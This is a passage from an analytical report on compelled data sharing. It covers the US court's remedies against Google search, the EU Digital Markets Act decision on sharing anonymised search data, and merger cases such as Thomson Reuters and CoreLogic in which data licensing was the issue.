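The judge also let Google keep paying to be the default, though it can no longer demand exclusivity and each contract must end within a year. A ban on payments could have hurt the browser developers and phone makers that rely on the money. It might also have helped Google, which would have saved tens of billions of dollars if Apple had kept it as the default without payment. But competitors still have to bid against Google for default positions, and the judge thought this made data sharing more important, because they would need better products to win.

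### What Google must share from its index

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), competitors do not get the copies of web pages in Google's index. For each page, Google must give them:

- an identification number and the web address
- a note of which other pages are duplicates
- the dates when Google first found the page and last crawled it
- a spam score
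- a flag for the type of device

A competitor still has to build a crawler, fetch the pages and process them. The index data would mainly help it find pages it does not know about. Witnesses told Mehta that building an index good enough for 80% of queries is expensive but achievable within a few years. The other 20% are much harder, because the answers are often on obscure pages. Google's lawyer said that even one release of the data would show what Google considers important and relevant.

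Google must give each competitor this information only once, within 30 days of the competitor's approval. The government had asked for regular updates, but the judge thought they would go beyond repairing the harm from the contracts. A competitor can revisit the listed pages to update its copies, but it must find new pages itself.

The judge also excluded Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections between them. It could be very useful to a competitor, but Google did not build it directly from user data, so it was not a fruit of the contracts. He left out information that Google gets from business partners because the government had not shown that competitors were unable to buy it on normal terms.

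### The user data behind Glue and RankEmbed

The more valuable part of the order requires Google to share click-and-query data from American users, specifically the data behind two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed.

Glue draws on an enormous log of queries, the results Google showed and what people did next, including what they clicked and where they hovered. RankEmbed is an AI model that can find a relevant page even if the page lacks some of the words in the query. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores that paid raters gave to search results. According to Mehta, RankEmbed particularly improved Google's answers to rare queries.

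Google has to hand over the logs used for both systems but can keep the human scores, the models, the algorithms and the ranking signals, which are the measures it uses to order pages. The order roughly separates what users produced from what Google's engineers produced, which also limits the damage to Google's incentives. Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, warned that the company would invest less if it had to keep sharing the results for up to ten years. His objection would have been stronger if Google had been told to give away its models. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, answered that stronger competitors would force Google to keep improving. The judge found her argument more convincing, partly because Google was already spending billions to keep up in AI.

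Google can charge only marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying one more copy. If preparing and delivering a dataset to another competitor cost $200,000, for example, Google could charge about that much. It could not charge for running the search engine that produced the data or for customers it might lose.

Google must release the user data at least twice during the judgment's six-year term, which began in February 2026. The court will set the exact number after taking advice and considering how useful the data remains once Google has applied the privacy protections. Two releases could help a competitor answer rare questions whose answers seldom change, such as how to repair an old washing machine, but would help little with questions about this week's news.

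In the full version of the September opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) supported its view of rare queries with Allcott and colleagues' figures for Bing. It also cited an OpenAI witness, who estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on such queries. These figures are good evidence that competitors need to answer rare queries well, but not that better answers would win them many users. Allcott and colleagues' simulation suggests that Bing, at least, would gain hardly any users from Google.

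The government also asked for the data that Google uses to choose and price advertisements. Mehta refused because the request was too broad and the government had not shown how the data would increase competition in search advertising.

### Why Google can keep the search data it uses for Gemini

The request most relevant to AI concerned Gemini, Google's family of language models. The government wanted Google to share the user data it uses to train models for Search and for AI products that people can search with, such as the Gemini chatbot.

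Google does not use click-and-query data to pre-train Gemini's base models. It considered doing so but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Its Search team does post-train the models for particular uses in search. The government argued that user data goes into models behind the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above Google's search results.

Mehta found little evidence that Google used the data in this way, and none that the data made Google's AI answers better than its rivals'. Gemini had no clear lead in factual accuracy or on other technical tests, and it was well behind in popularity. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini 7%. Google estimated that Gemini received 140 million queries a day in March 2025 and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Mehta concluded that sharing the data was not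 needed to promote competition, even if Google did use some of it in post-training.

Google's decision not to use the data for pre-training is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Google already had the data and a strong reason to improve Gemini, so the decision suggests it did not think the data worth using. The same court had earlier inferred that user data was valuable for search because Google kept paying to store so much of it. Both inferences are imperfect, but they rely on what Google did with its own money rather than on what it said in court.

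Popularity is weaker evidence because ChatGPT was well established before Gemini appeared, so Gemini could have had fewer users even if search data had improved its answers a lot. The test results have a similar weakness, because a model can benefit from exclusive data and still only match rivals that are better in other ways. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Gemini post-trained with and without the search data.

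The market has also changed since the hearing in spring 2025, though later results are consistent with the finding. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon still trailed models from Anthropic and Moonshot, neither of which has Google's search logs. The ruling is decent evidence that search data does not give an AI developer a decisive advantage. It does not cover chatbot conversations, which may be better training data for a chatbot.

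### Syndicated results and Brave's objection

A new search engine needs time to build an index, and users who get poor results at the start may never come back. Google must therefore also offer syndication, in which it answers some of a competitor's queries and the competitor shows the results as part of its own service. Google must supply search advertisements too, so that the competitor can earn money from its results pages.

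In the first year, a competitor can send Google up to 40% of its American queries and must answer the rest itself or through another supplier. The limit then falls over five years at a pace the court will set. Mehta based the 40% figure on testimony that competitors can soon learn to answer 80% of queries. He doubled the remaining 20% because it was unclear how rare a query has to be before a small engine struggles with it.

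The government also wanted Google to sell these results at marginal cost. The most effective objection came from Brave, a small company that makes a browser and a search engine. Brave is the only American company besides Google and Microsoft with an index that can answer all its users' queries, and it sells results to other companies.

Suppose an independent engine spends half a cent on each answer, including the cost of keeping up its index, and one more answer costs Google a tenth of a cent. If Google had to sell answers at a tenth of a cent, the independent engine could match that price only at a loss. New companies would have little reason to build an index, since they could put their own brand on Google's results for almost nothing. Brave was protecting its own sales, but the argument is sound, and Mehta accepted it. The argument is weaker against sharing click logs at marginal cost,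 because Google does not normally sell them.

Google must instead offer competitors financial terms no worse than those it gives its other syndication customers. This could partly bring back the problem Brave described. In the later dispute over wording, Google told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it sometimes sells search results below marginal cost to customers who also take its advertisements. A competitor might demand the low price without the advertisements. The court thought this unlikely because search engines need advertising revenue, and it left the rule in place. If the court is wrong, Brave could face even lower prices than those it objected to.

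Google also wanted to control how competitors displayed its results, for example by making them keep the order or add the words "Powered by Google". The court refused because this would produce copies of Google, whereas OpenAI wanted to use the results in a different kind of product. But competitors cannot copy the results in bulk to build an index, send made-up queries to test their systems, or train language models on the results. The rules for the click logs are looser and let competitors use the logs to improve their algorithms. An AI company could therefore apparently use Google's click data, but not its search results, to train the part of its chatbot that looks for web pages.

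### Who is a Qualified Competitor

Only a Qualified Competitor can receive the data and the syndicated results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia requires a company to:

- offer, or be a potential entrant in, general search, search text advertising or general question-answering AI in the United States
- meet data security standards and accept regular security and privacy audits
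- show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the markets for general search or search text advertising
- pose no risk to American national security
- renew its approval every year

The words "or with" cover AI companies that compete with search engines but don't run one. Mehta included them because chatbots had become the most serious threat to Google's search monopoly. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, possibly because of chatbots. Chatbots also rely on search. Many look up web pages before answering, a technique called grounding, to use information newer than their training data. Mehta did not want Google to use its power in search to dominate chatbots too.

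Google argued that AI products fell outside the markets in the case. It lost that argument but got a narrower definition of the AI products covered. The government's definition included anything that used generative AI, which could have included photo editors. The final definition covers only products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics.

Oddly, OpenAI could receive Google's data and use it to improve ChatGPT, although by its own figures it was far ahead of Google in chatbots. The judge's reasoning is still coherent, because OpenAI would receive the data as a challenger in search, where Google has the monopoly. But the order could help the leader in chatbots while weakening the leader in search.

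Google proposed the yearly renewal. The government called it red tape, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia worried that a company might get the data and then give up its plans to compete. An audit might discover this only after the damage was done. The court expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble renewing.

Competitors must also sign a licence. They cannot sell the data or share it, even with a partner in a joint venture, unless the court or its Technical Committee agrees. The court expected the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after Google applies privacy protections. The Justice Department and the states choose those protections with the committee's advice, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Strong protections could remove many of the rare queries that make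 the data useful, since an unusual query can identify the person who typed it.

### Disputes over carrying out the order

The Technical Committee, which Google pays for, has five experts in fields such as software, economics and privacy. It advises on who qualifies and how often Google must release data, and it can inspect Google's source code. Without the committee, the order would be more open to the objection in *Trinko* that judges should not impose duties they cannot supervise.

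Google can object to anything the committee recommends. In spring 2026, Google and a group of states led by Colorado disagreed about how much confidential material Google could see when preparing its objections. A company applying to become a Qualified Competitor has to explain how it plans to take customers from Google. Google wanted its outside lawyers to see these plans automatically. The states wanted to keep the plans from everyone connected with Google unless a judge had reviewed them first.

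In its *Order* (2026) of 29 May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted the Justice Department's compromise, under which Google can get the information behind a recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. The judge also refused to give Google everything the committee had considered on other matters, because companies might then stop talking to it. This seems right, since a newcomer could lose more by revealing its plans to Google than it would gain from the data.

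The two sides have continued to disagree about the order's scope. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google told the judge that the Justice Department and the states were seeking unreasonable measures that went beyond what he had intended.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Google wants the court to reverse the finding that the company broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its main argument: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google had earlier argued that no browser developer, phone maker or wireless carrier had wanted a different search engine as its default. If true, this helps explain why these companies chose Google, but not why Google needed exclusive contracts.

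If Google wins this argument, the duty to share data would disappear, because there would be no violation to remedy. Even if it loses, the appeals court could narrow the order. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the duties to deal have no causal connection to the violation. Google's 80% share in 2009 gives that argument some support, but "no connection" is too strong, because Google conceded that default positions brought it extra searches, and each one added to its data.

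The Justice Department and the states defend the finding against Google but say the remedies are too weak. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want the D.C. Circuit to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains.

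Allcott and colleagues found that inertia and mistaken beliefs protect Google much more than its data does, which gives the enforcers some support. But a ban on payments would reduce that inertia only if Apple and the phone makers then chose another default. An Apple executive testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers.

On 7 May 2026 Google lost its bid for a stay, which would have delayed compliance during the appeal, so it may have to hand over data before the D.C. Circuit rules. If Google then won, a judge could order competitors to delete their copies, but it would be much harder to remove the data's influence on ranking systems already trained on it. That gives Google a reason to want a quick decision. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as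 9 December 2026. Even on that schedule, a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

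## The EU order that Google share search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share search data without any finding that it broke the law, whereas in the United States the duty follows from such a finding by a court. Article 6(11) of the DMA applies to any search engine that the European Commission has designated as a gatekeeper, a platform that businesses depend on to reach users. Google Search is the only one so far. Google must give competing search engines its "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, after anonymising users' personal data. A competitor does not have to prove that the data is indispensable.

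The article leaves open how much anonymisation is enough, what price is fair and whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. Google and the Commission argued about these points for more than two years before the Commission settled them in a binding decision on 16 July 2026. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such a decision specifies how to comply with the DMA. The decision does not judge whether Google has broken the law, so it carries no fine.

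### Why almost nobody bought Google's first dataset

Google opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the programme in its account of the Commission's reasoning. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also left out figures for results that fewer than five signed-in users had seen.

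According to Google's figures, these rules removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches. The percentages differ because a few popular queries account for a large share of searches. Suppose people make 65 searches for three popular phrases and 35 searches for phrases that are each typed only once. Removing the phrases typed once deletes 35% of the searches but 35 of the 38 phrases, or 92%.

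The missing queries were the most useful ones, because small search engines struggle mainly with rare queries, as the Cliqz experiment found. Google's data was about four and a half months old on average when a customer received it, and it showed no location more precise than the country. A full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the customer's revenue. Only one company signed up, and it bought a small sample.

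### Who can apply

The July decision makes the data available to companies that offer a search engine in the EU, including providers of AI chatbots that search the web. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and cannot handle searches for a particular website. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any search engine, and that chatbots can give a website's address when asked.

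According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a company must:

- have offered a search engine in the EU for the past two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million
- have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year
- be free of EU sanctions and of control by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk
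- keep the data in the European Economic Area or somewhere with equivalent protection
- pass an independent audit before it receives the data, another within six months, and one every year after that

### What Google must share

Google must share what people typed, the results it showed them, the position of each result and what users did next, including how long they hovered over a result and how soon they came back to the results page. It does not have to share its algorithms. The order also covers data from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. The Commission decided that the Gemini chatbot is another way to access Google Search, but it has not yet set terms for sharing Gemini's data.

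Google must disclose that an ad appeared and how people reacted to it, but not the advertiser's link. Ad clicks help competitors interpret the other clicks. For example, "odm" can refer to hockey results or to a type of manufacturer. Suppose 70% of people click an ad for hockey results, 10% click an ordinary hockey link and 20% click a link about manufacturers. A competitor that saw only the clicks on ordinary links would conclude that most people meant manufacturers. If it also saw the ad clicks, it would at least know that the ordinary links received only 30% of all clicks.

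Google must deliver the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. Each company can receive it for up to five years and keep each batch for 13 months. The Commission expects the delay and the five-year limit to encourage companies to develop their own technology. The US order guarantees only two releases of user data, so the EU data would be much fresher.

### How AOL and Netflix users lost their anonymity

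Search data is hard to anonymise because people reveal so much in what they type. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs in which a number replaced each user's name, so anyone could collect all the searches made under the same number. One user's searches covered numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. None of these would identify someone by itself, but together they narrow the possibilities to very few people. Journalists identified individual users by reading their searches in sequence.

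*The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, an article on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, describes how researchers identified some Netflix customers from film ratings that the company had released without names. The researchers matched the dates of those ratings with the dates of ratings posted publicly on the film website IMDb.

### How Google must anonymise the data

Damien Desfontaines, a former Google privacy specialist who writes under the pen name Ted, explains the new method in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. The Commission paid him to help design the method.

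Google removes account names, IP addresses, device numbers and exact times, and puts the records in random order. If Anna searches for a knee surgeon, a bus timetable and her own street, the recipient sees three unconnected records among millions. This prevents a simple repeat of the AOL case, but it also hides how people refine their searches. Google must therefore link as many as three consecutive queries if the user clicked a suggested query or added words to the previous one. For example, someone might type "grand prix" and then "grand prix attack", a chess opening.

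Google splits each query into single words and items such as full names, addresses and phone numbers. It deletes the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each of these in the past 13 months. A query containing a password or parcel number would fail this test, but a unique query can pass if all its parts are common. Perhaps only one person has ever typed "late-night pharmacy sendling parking", but many have searched for each word, so Google keeps the record. According to PPC Land, this rule removes 10% to 20% of unique queries, whereas Google's old rule removed nearly all of them. Google must also delete unusually long queries, because people sometimes paste private text into the search box. The limit for English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.

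**Groups of at least 1,000 users.** This step uses k-anonymity, a rule that each person must share their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others in the data. Here *k* is 1,000, and the details are location, type of device and language. Google first replaces the exact location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people. It then counts the users with the same details that day, as in this example with invented numbers:

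| User's details | Matching users in the region | Matching users in the country | Location the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, phone, German | 60,000 | Not needed | Bonn |
| Bonn, tablet, Danish | 40 | 1,300 | Germany |
| Bonn, tablet, Maltese | 1 | 12 | None, because Google deletes the record |

If someone knows that Anna lives in Bonn, uses a tablet and searches in Danish, those details do not show which queries are hers, because her queries are mixed with those of 1,299 other people. The European Commission expects 95% of users to be in much larger groups, of at least 29,000 people, while Ted gives the figure as 25,000.

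K-anonymity protects the details attached to a query but not its text. Wolters Kluwer points out that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. For example, "divorce lawyer head teacher" followed by the name of a village might describe only one person, though a reader could not be sure whether the head teacher or a curious neighbour had typed it.

Contracts add further protection. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, and they cannot pass it on or try to identify anyone in it. They also cannot combine it with other data, because researchers identified some Netflix users by combining datasets.

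### Whether the anonymisation is good enough

The Commission requires Google to hide the identity of the person who searched, but not of the people they searched for. If Anna looks up Bob, the data can still contain Bob's name, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies to it. The Commission also allows contracts to provide part of the privacy protection. Google argued that the data must be anonymous before it leaves the company, because a contract cannot make identifiable data anonymous.

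The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that promotes consistent application of the GDPR, largely supported the Commission on these two points. On 5 May its chair, Talus (2026), sent the board's comments on an earlier draft. The board accepted that contracts can reduce the remaining risk but wanted the decision to state that altering the data must play a "prominent role". The Commission adopted that wording and raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000. Talus did not endorse the whole scheme and warned that the same method might not be sufficient elsewhere. That warning matters for any similar rule on chatbot conversations, which are usually longer than searches and can contain more personal details.

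Google attacked the draft with its own experiment. PPC Land reports that Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist, told the Commission that a team had identified individual users in under two hours. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, had ignored the contractual safeguards and had picked the worst cases. It considers the risk that remains in the altered data too high only if an attacker could do one of three things:

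- choose a person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random record and have a significant chance of identifying its author with high certainty
- identify a large number of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods

The Commission thought Google had not shown any of these. But the draft had weaknesses. Ted says the Commission's team enlarged the regions and the minimum groups partly because of Google's findings, and TechRadar reports that Brave also thought the draft failed to protect users. Google's two-hour result is therefore good evidence against the draft, but it does not show how well the final method works.

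Two outside experts tested for the Commission whether an attacker could link separate queries by the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, the success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar topics, and little better than guessing for unrelated ones. It was about 50% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000. Google spotted that the experts' report had wrongly given this last figure as 20%. Linking two nearly identical queries reveals little, so these results are fairly reassuring. But Google objected that the tests concentrated on English queries from a single day, and recipients can keep the data for 13 months. A person who searches for the same unusual hobby every week might be easier to track over a year.

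Google also offered an alternative that would replace a rare query with the most similar popular one. The Commission objected that "bus from dundrum to red cow" would become "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. It calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

The public consultation is a poor guide to independent opinion. Google asked more than 60 outside parties to take part and confirmed that it had paid several respondents. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits.

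Both sides accept that someone might identify a few users, but they disagree about whether the law allows that risk. If anonymisation has to make identification practically impossible, as Google argues, Google probably could not share many rare queries.

### The ban on training general-purpose AI models

Companies can use the data only to improve search, which includes correcting spelling, ranking results, deciding which pages to crawl and helping a chatbot find web pages before it answers. They cannot use it for advertising, systematic copying of Google's results or training general-purpose AI models. OpenAI could therefore use the data to train a system that chooses pages for ChatGPT to read, but not the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

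This distinction will be hard to apply if one model both chooses the pages and writes the answer. A developer might then have to build a separate model for search. Recipients must keep records of the models they train on the data and test whether those models reproduce it. Auditors will be able to check these records and tests.

The ban follows from the purpose of Article 6(11), which is to increase competition between search engines. It also limits a privacy risk, because language models can memorise rare text and repeat it to other users. Talus wrote that the board at first thought recipients could train any of their AI models on the data. *Beyond Privacy Friction*, a commentary on the draft, argued that the scheme should not become "a general AI data pipeline".

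Google's search logs are training data, so the EU has shown that a law can compel a company to share such data, but only in narrow circumstances. Legislators chose one kind of data for one market, and the Commission limited the data's use to that market. An essential facilities claim is also tied to a particular market, as hiQ's was. The order therefore gives some support to such a claim from a small search engine, but almost none to one from a developer that says it needs Google's logs to build a general-purpose model.

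Google chose not to pre-train Gemini on its click-and-query data, which suggests that other developers lose little from the ban. The ban itself is weaker evidence that the logs would be useless for that purpose, because the Commission did not have to decide the question.

The Commission believes that search data helps Google's chatbots find web pages better than ChatGPT, Claude or Mistral's chatbot can. This is compatible with Judge Mehta's finding that Gemini had no clear lead in accuracy, because a chatbot can find better pages without writing more accurate answers.

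Because of the decision to treat chatbots as search engines, OpenAI could eventually have to share its own search data. This would happen if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a gatekeeper search engine under the DMA. The Commission had already designated it a very large search engine under a different law in August 2026, when it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The duty to share would not cover conversations unrelated to search.

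### The price and Google's incentives

Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing the data, plus a return on the money it invests to share it. The return cannot exceed Google's cost of capital, the average return that its investors and lenders require. Suppose setting up the system costs €10 million and five companies are interested at the start. Before any return, each pays €2 million, as does any company that joins later. Each also pays an equal share of the yearly running costs.

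Google wanted a price based on what the data is worth to competitors. Its own estimates using this approach, the highest between $20 billion and $25 billion, varied so widely that there is good reason not to rely on them. The Commission allows an extra margin for very large buyers, such as those with a market value of at least €75 billion, so Microsoft would probably pay more than a small search engine.

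The strongest criticism of cost-based pricing, made by Wolters Kluwer, is that it gives Google a reason to delay sharing or to make the data less useful. Google would earn almost nothing from sharing and might lose users to the companies it supplies, whereas a company that licenses a patent wants more customers because each one brings in money. Value-based pricing would not necessarily solve this. Google charged value-based prices in its first programme and still removed nearly all the rare queries.

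The Commission limits Google's discretion by specifying the data fields and thresholds and by requiring Google to detect personal data with publicly available tools. Google must report every quarter how much data each tool and rule removed. Companies can test samples of the data before they buy it.

But Google produces those reports itself. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a complaint by Aurélien Mähl, who works on public policy at the search engine DuckDuckGo. Mähl says that companies receiving the data must undergo strict outside audits, while no outside auditor checks Google's costs and filters. In the example above, if Google claimed the system had cost €20 million instead of €10 million, each company would pay €4 million instead of €2 million.

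The Commission can audit Google's costs itself and order a new calculation, but its experience so far suggests that this could be slow. In March 2025 it asked Google for a week of Irish search data. It got access in July, found inconsistencies and received a new version in September. This history supports DuckDuckGo's complaint, although DuckDuckGo would benefit from tougher checks.

### Who might be shut out

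Google also decides whether an applicant meets the conditions, including whether it is controlled by a foreign state that poses a security risk. Wolters Kluwer objects that this is a job for public authorities, which have access to intelligence that Google lacks. Google also has a commercial reason to turn competitors away. The Commission replies that the criteria are objective. It reviews the application form, and only it can exempt Google from supplying a particular company on grounds of public security. Even so, a mistaken refusal could delay a start-up by months.

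The €50 million requirement could exclude a newcomer with good technology and little money. As written, the rule also appears to exclude a three-year-old company that launched its search engine last year, however much it has raised. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers will miss out and suggests they could buy search results from larger companies that have used the data to improve.

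The conditions protect privacy, because they stop people from setting up a fake search engine just to get the data. But they shut out some of the smallest search engines, which have the most to gain from the data. Established companies may also benefit sooner. Rijo reports that Bing and DuckDuckGo already have the infrastructure to use the data, while the smaller European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would have to build it.

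### The court challenge and the timetable

Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a Google statement saying the order would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". Google has also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December.

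To win a suspension, Google must show, among other things, that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Privacy is its best argument here, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a person's searches. The Commission can answer that only audited companies will receive the data and that they must delete it after 13 months. A suspension could matter a great deal, as it did for IMS Health, because the order against that company never took effect again.

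Google argued that sharing its rankings would also let competitors copy the output of its algorithms. This argument has some merit, since a competitor could train a model to imitate the order of Google's results, much as developers distil language models. The Commission replied that the DMA explicitly lists ranking data among the data to be shared. The contracts forbid systematic copying of Google's results, but it may be hard to tell copying from learning.

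Google has opened applications for the search data. It planned to provide the licence agreement from 17 September and data samples from 16 November. It must set the final price by January 2027, when sharing is due to begin. Each company must pass its first audit before it receives the full dataset.

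## Mergers in which data was the issue

Thomson and Reuters had to sell copies of four databases to win approval for their 2008 merger. Westlaw was not among them, and no court has made Thomson Reuters license it to a competitor. Merger review can address control of data more easily than refusal-to-deal law can because the authority compares the market after the merger with the market as it would otherwise have been. It can object if competition would suffer, even if rivals could survive without the data.

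Merging companies also have a strong reason to cooperate, because offering to share data is usually quicker than fighting in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2008) explains that the Thomson settlement gave the government all or nearly all of what it could have won at trial. The Supreme Court raised the problem in *Trinko* that a judge who orders sharing has to set the price, and a sale avoids this. Thomson had to find buyers by a deadline and agree on a price with them. If it had failed, a trustee would have sold the databases.

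### Combining data and cutting off rivals

Authorities have two main theories of how a merger involving data can harm competition. One is that the companies combine their datasets, so a newcomer has to collect more data to compete. The other is that the companies stop competing with each other through the data they hold, which the National Law Review notes can do harm even if the datasets stay separate.

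The other theory is input foreclosure, in which the merged company withholds data that its rivals need or makes it more expensive. *Case M.9660* (2020), the European Commission's decision on Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, considers whether the merged company could cut rivals off, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer. The data has to be important to rivals, which is easier to prove than indispensability, but the merged company must also have significant market power over it.

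Whether a merged company would gain by withholding data from a rival depends on how many of the rival's customers would switch to it. Suppose a company earns €10 million a year by selling data to a software maker, and then merges with one of the software maker's competitors. If it stops supplying the data, the software maker loses 10,000 customers. If 40% of them move to the merged company, which earns €3,000 from each, it gains €12 million and loses €10 million in data sales. If only 30% move, it gains €9 million, so it is better off continuing to sell the data.

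Neither theory is new. *Data in EU Merger Control* (2018) identifies several cases over the previous 20 years in which data was crucial. The early cases are useful because the data itself was the product, so authorities could order companies to sell or license it.

### Thomson and Reuters

Thomson and Reuters both sold financial data to banks and investors. The U.S. Department of Justice objected to the merger in three markets:

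| Data | Position of the two companies | Copy they had to sell | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and related facts | Two of the top four suppliers | Thomson's | FactSet |
| Analysts' forecasts of earnings | Over 70% of the market together | Reuters' | Capital IQ |
| Analysts' research reports, resold after a delay | Over 90% of the market together | Reuters' | Capital IQ |

Much of the raw data was available to others. Suppliers copied figures from companies' financial statements, converted them to a common accounting standard and corrected errors. Customers would pay more for a long history of consistently calculated figures because they used it to test investment methods. An analyst might check whether a method would have predicted the past ten years of share prices. A newcomer would have had to reconstruct those years of data to serve these customers.

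The department also feared input foreclosure. Some competitors bought their data from Thomson or Reuters and resold it, so the merged company could have raised their costs or stopped supplying them.

Besides copies of the files, the buyers received the software behind the databases and the chance to hire key employees, whom the merged company could not hire back for 18 months. It also had to offer updates to research reports for up to a year and to the other data for up to 18 months. Banks and brokers had rights in the material they supplied, so the company had to ask them to let the buyers use it too. For two years it could not sign new exclusive contracts with those that supplied forecasts and reports.

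The European Commission required the sale of a fourth database, Reuters' economic data, according to Canada's Competition Bureau (2008). Finextra's *Capital IQ buys copy of Reuters estimates and research-on-demand databases* reports that Thomson Reuters kept copies of what it sold. The remedy therefore created a second owner without taking the asset away from the first, unlike the sale of a factory.

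The sales seem to have worked. FactSet (2008) put the cost of 18 months of support at about $9 million, a significant part of it for daily updates. FactSet then took over collecting the data and announced, as A-Team Insight reported, that more than 850 employees had worked on the project and that it had expanded the database. Capital IQ also finished its transition and reported more than 850 contributors of forecasts and research, covering over 16,000 companies.

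These accounts come from the buyers and do not show what happened to prices, but they are good evidence that a company can turn a copied database into an independent source if it has the staff to maintain it. Maintenance is expensive. If each of FactSet's 850 employees cost only $20,000 a year, wages would total $17 million annually, well above the price of the temporary support. An AI developer that received a rival's user feedback would have the same difficulty, because the data would soon be out of date unless the developer could collect more.

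### Dun & Bradstreet's lists of teachers

In February 2009 a division of the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet bought Quality Education Data (QED) for about $29 million. Both sold contact details of American schools and teachers to publishers and other companies that wanted to advertise to them. The deal was too small to require advance notice to the authorities, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged it in May 2010, more than a year after it was complete. The FTC alleged that the deal gave Dun & Bradstreet over 90% of the market.

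School addresses are public, and a marketer could get some names from teachers' associations. But the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) found that the associations' lists covered fewer people and were updated less often. A small company would have needed at least several years to build a comparable database and a reputation for accuracy.

Dun & Bradstreet settled by selling an updated database and the QED name to MCH, a small competitor. Other terms made it easier for customers to switch. For 21 months, certain customers could end their contracts without penalty at 30 days' notice. Dun & Bradstreet also had to offer a discount of up to 30% on names that a buyer had already obtained from MCH, so that customers using both suppliers would not pay full price twice.

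The order's most instructive term made Dun & Bradstreet provide a table matching its identification numbers for schools to QED's. The two companies had numbered schools differently, and customers had built their own records around those numbers. The table addressed the kind of dependence that drug companies had on IMS Health's map of Germany.

The FTC finalised the order before asking for public comments so that MCH could compete for that year's back-to-school sales. It expected MCH to restore the lost competition, but nobody appears to have published price or market-share figures that would show whether MCH did.

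### CoreLogic and the missing records

CoreLogic and DataQuick sold nationwide property data based on the records of local tax assessors and the offices that register sales and mortgages. According to the FTC, they were two of only three such suppliers when CoreLogic bought DataQuick in 2014. DataQuick licensed most of its data from CoreLogic, so selling off only the data DataQuick had collected itself would not have created a real competitor. The FTC instead ordered CoreLogic to license the data to another company, RealtyTrac, and to keep the data updated for at least five years.

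CoreLogic assured the FTC that it could do this, and in April 2014 it reported that it was delivering everything required. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Modifying Order*, RealtyTrac soon noticed that data was missing and kept finding gaps for at least two years. CoreLogic responded to individual requests but never identified everything DataQuick had used. It then told the FTC that it had no right to pass on some data from other companies, and offered to introduce RealtyTrac to those companies.

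The data CoreLogic did provide also had quality problems. In 2015 CoreLogic stopped having outsiders test a product that estimated property values automatically, and it did not tell RealtyTrac. RealtyTrac later found a serious fault in the product that CoreLogic's own checks had missed. The FTC concluded that CoreLogic had violated the order, damaged RealtyTrac's reputation and made RealtyTrac spend money finding the gaps. CoreLogic denied any violation.

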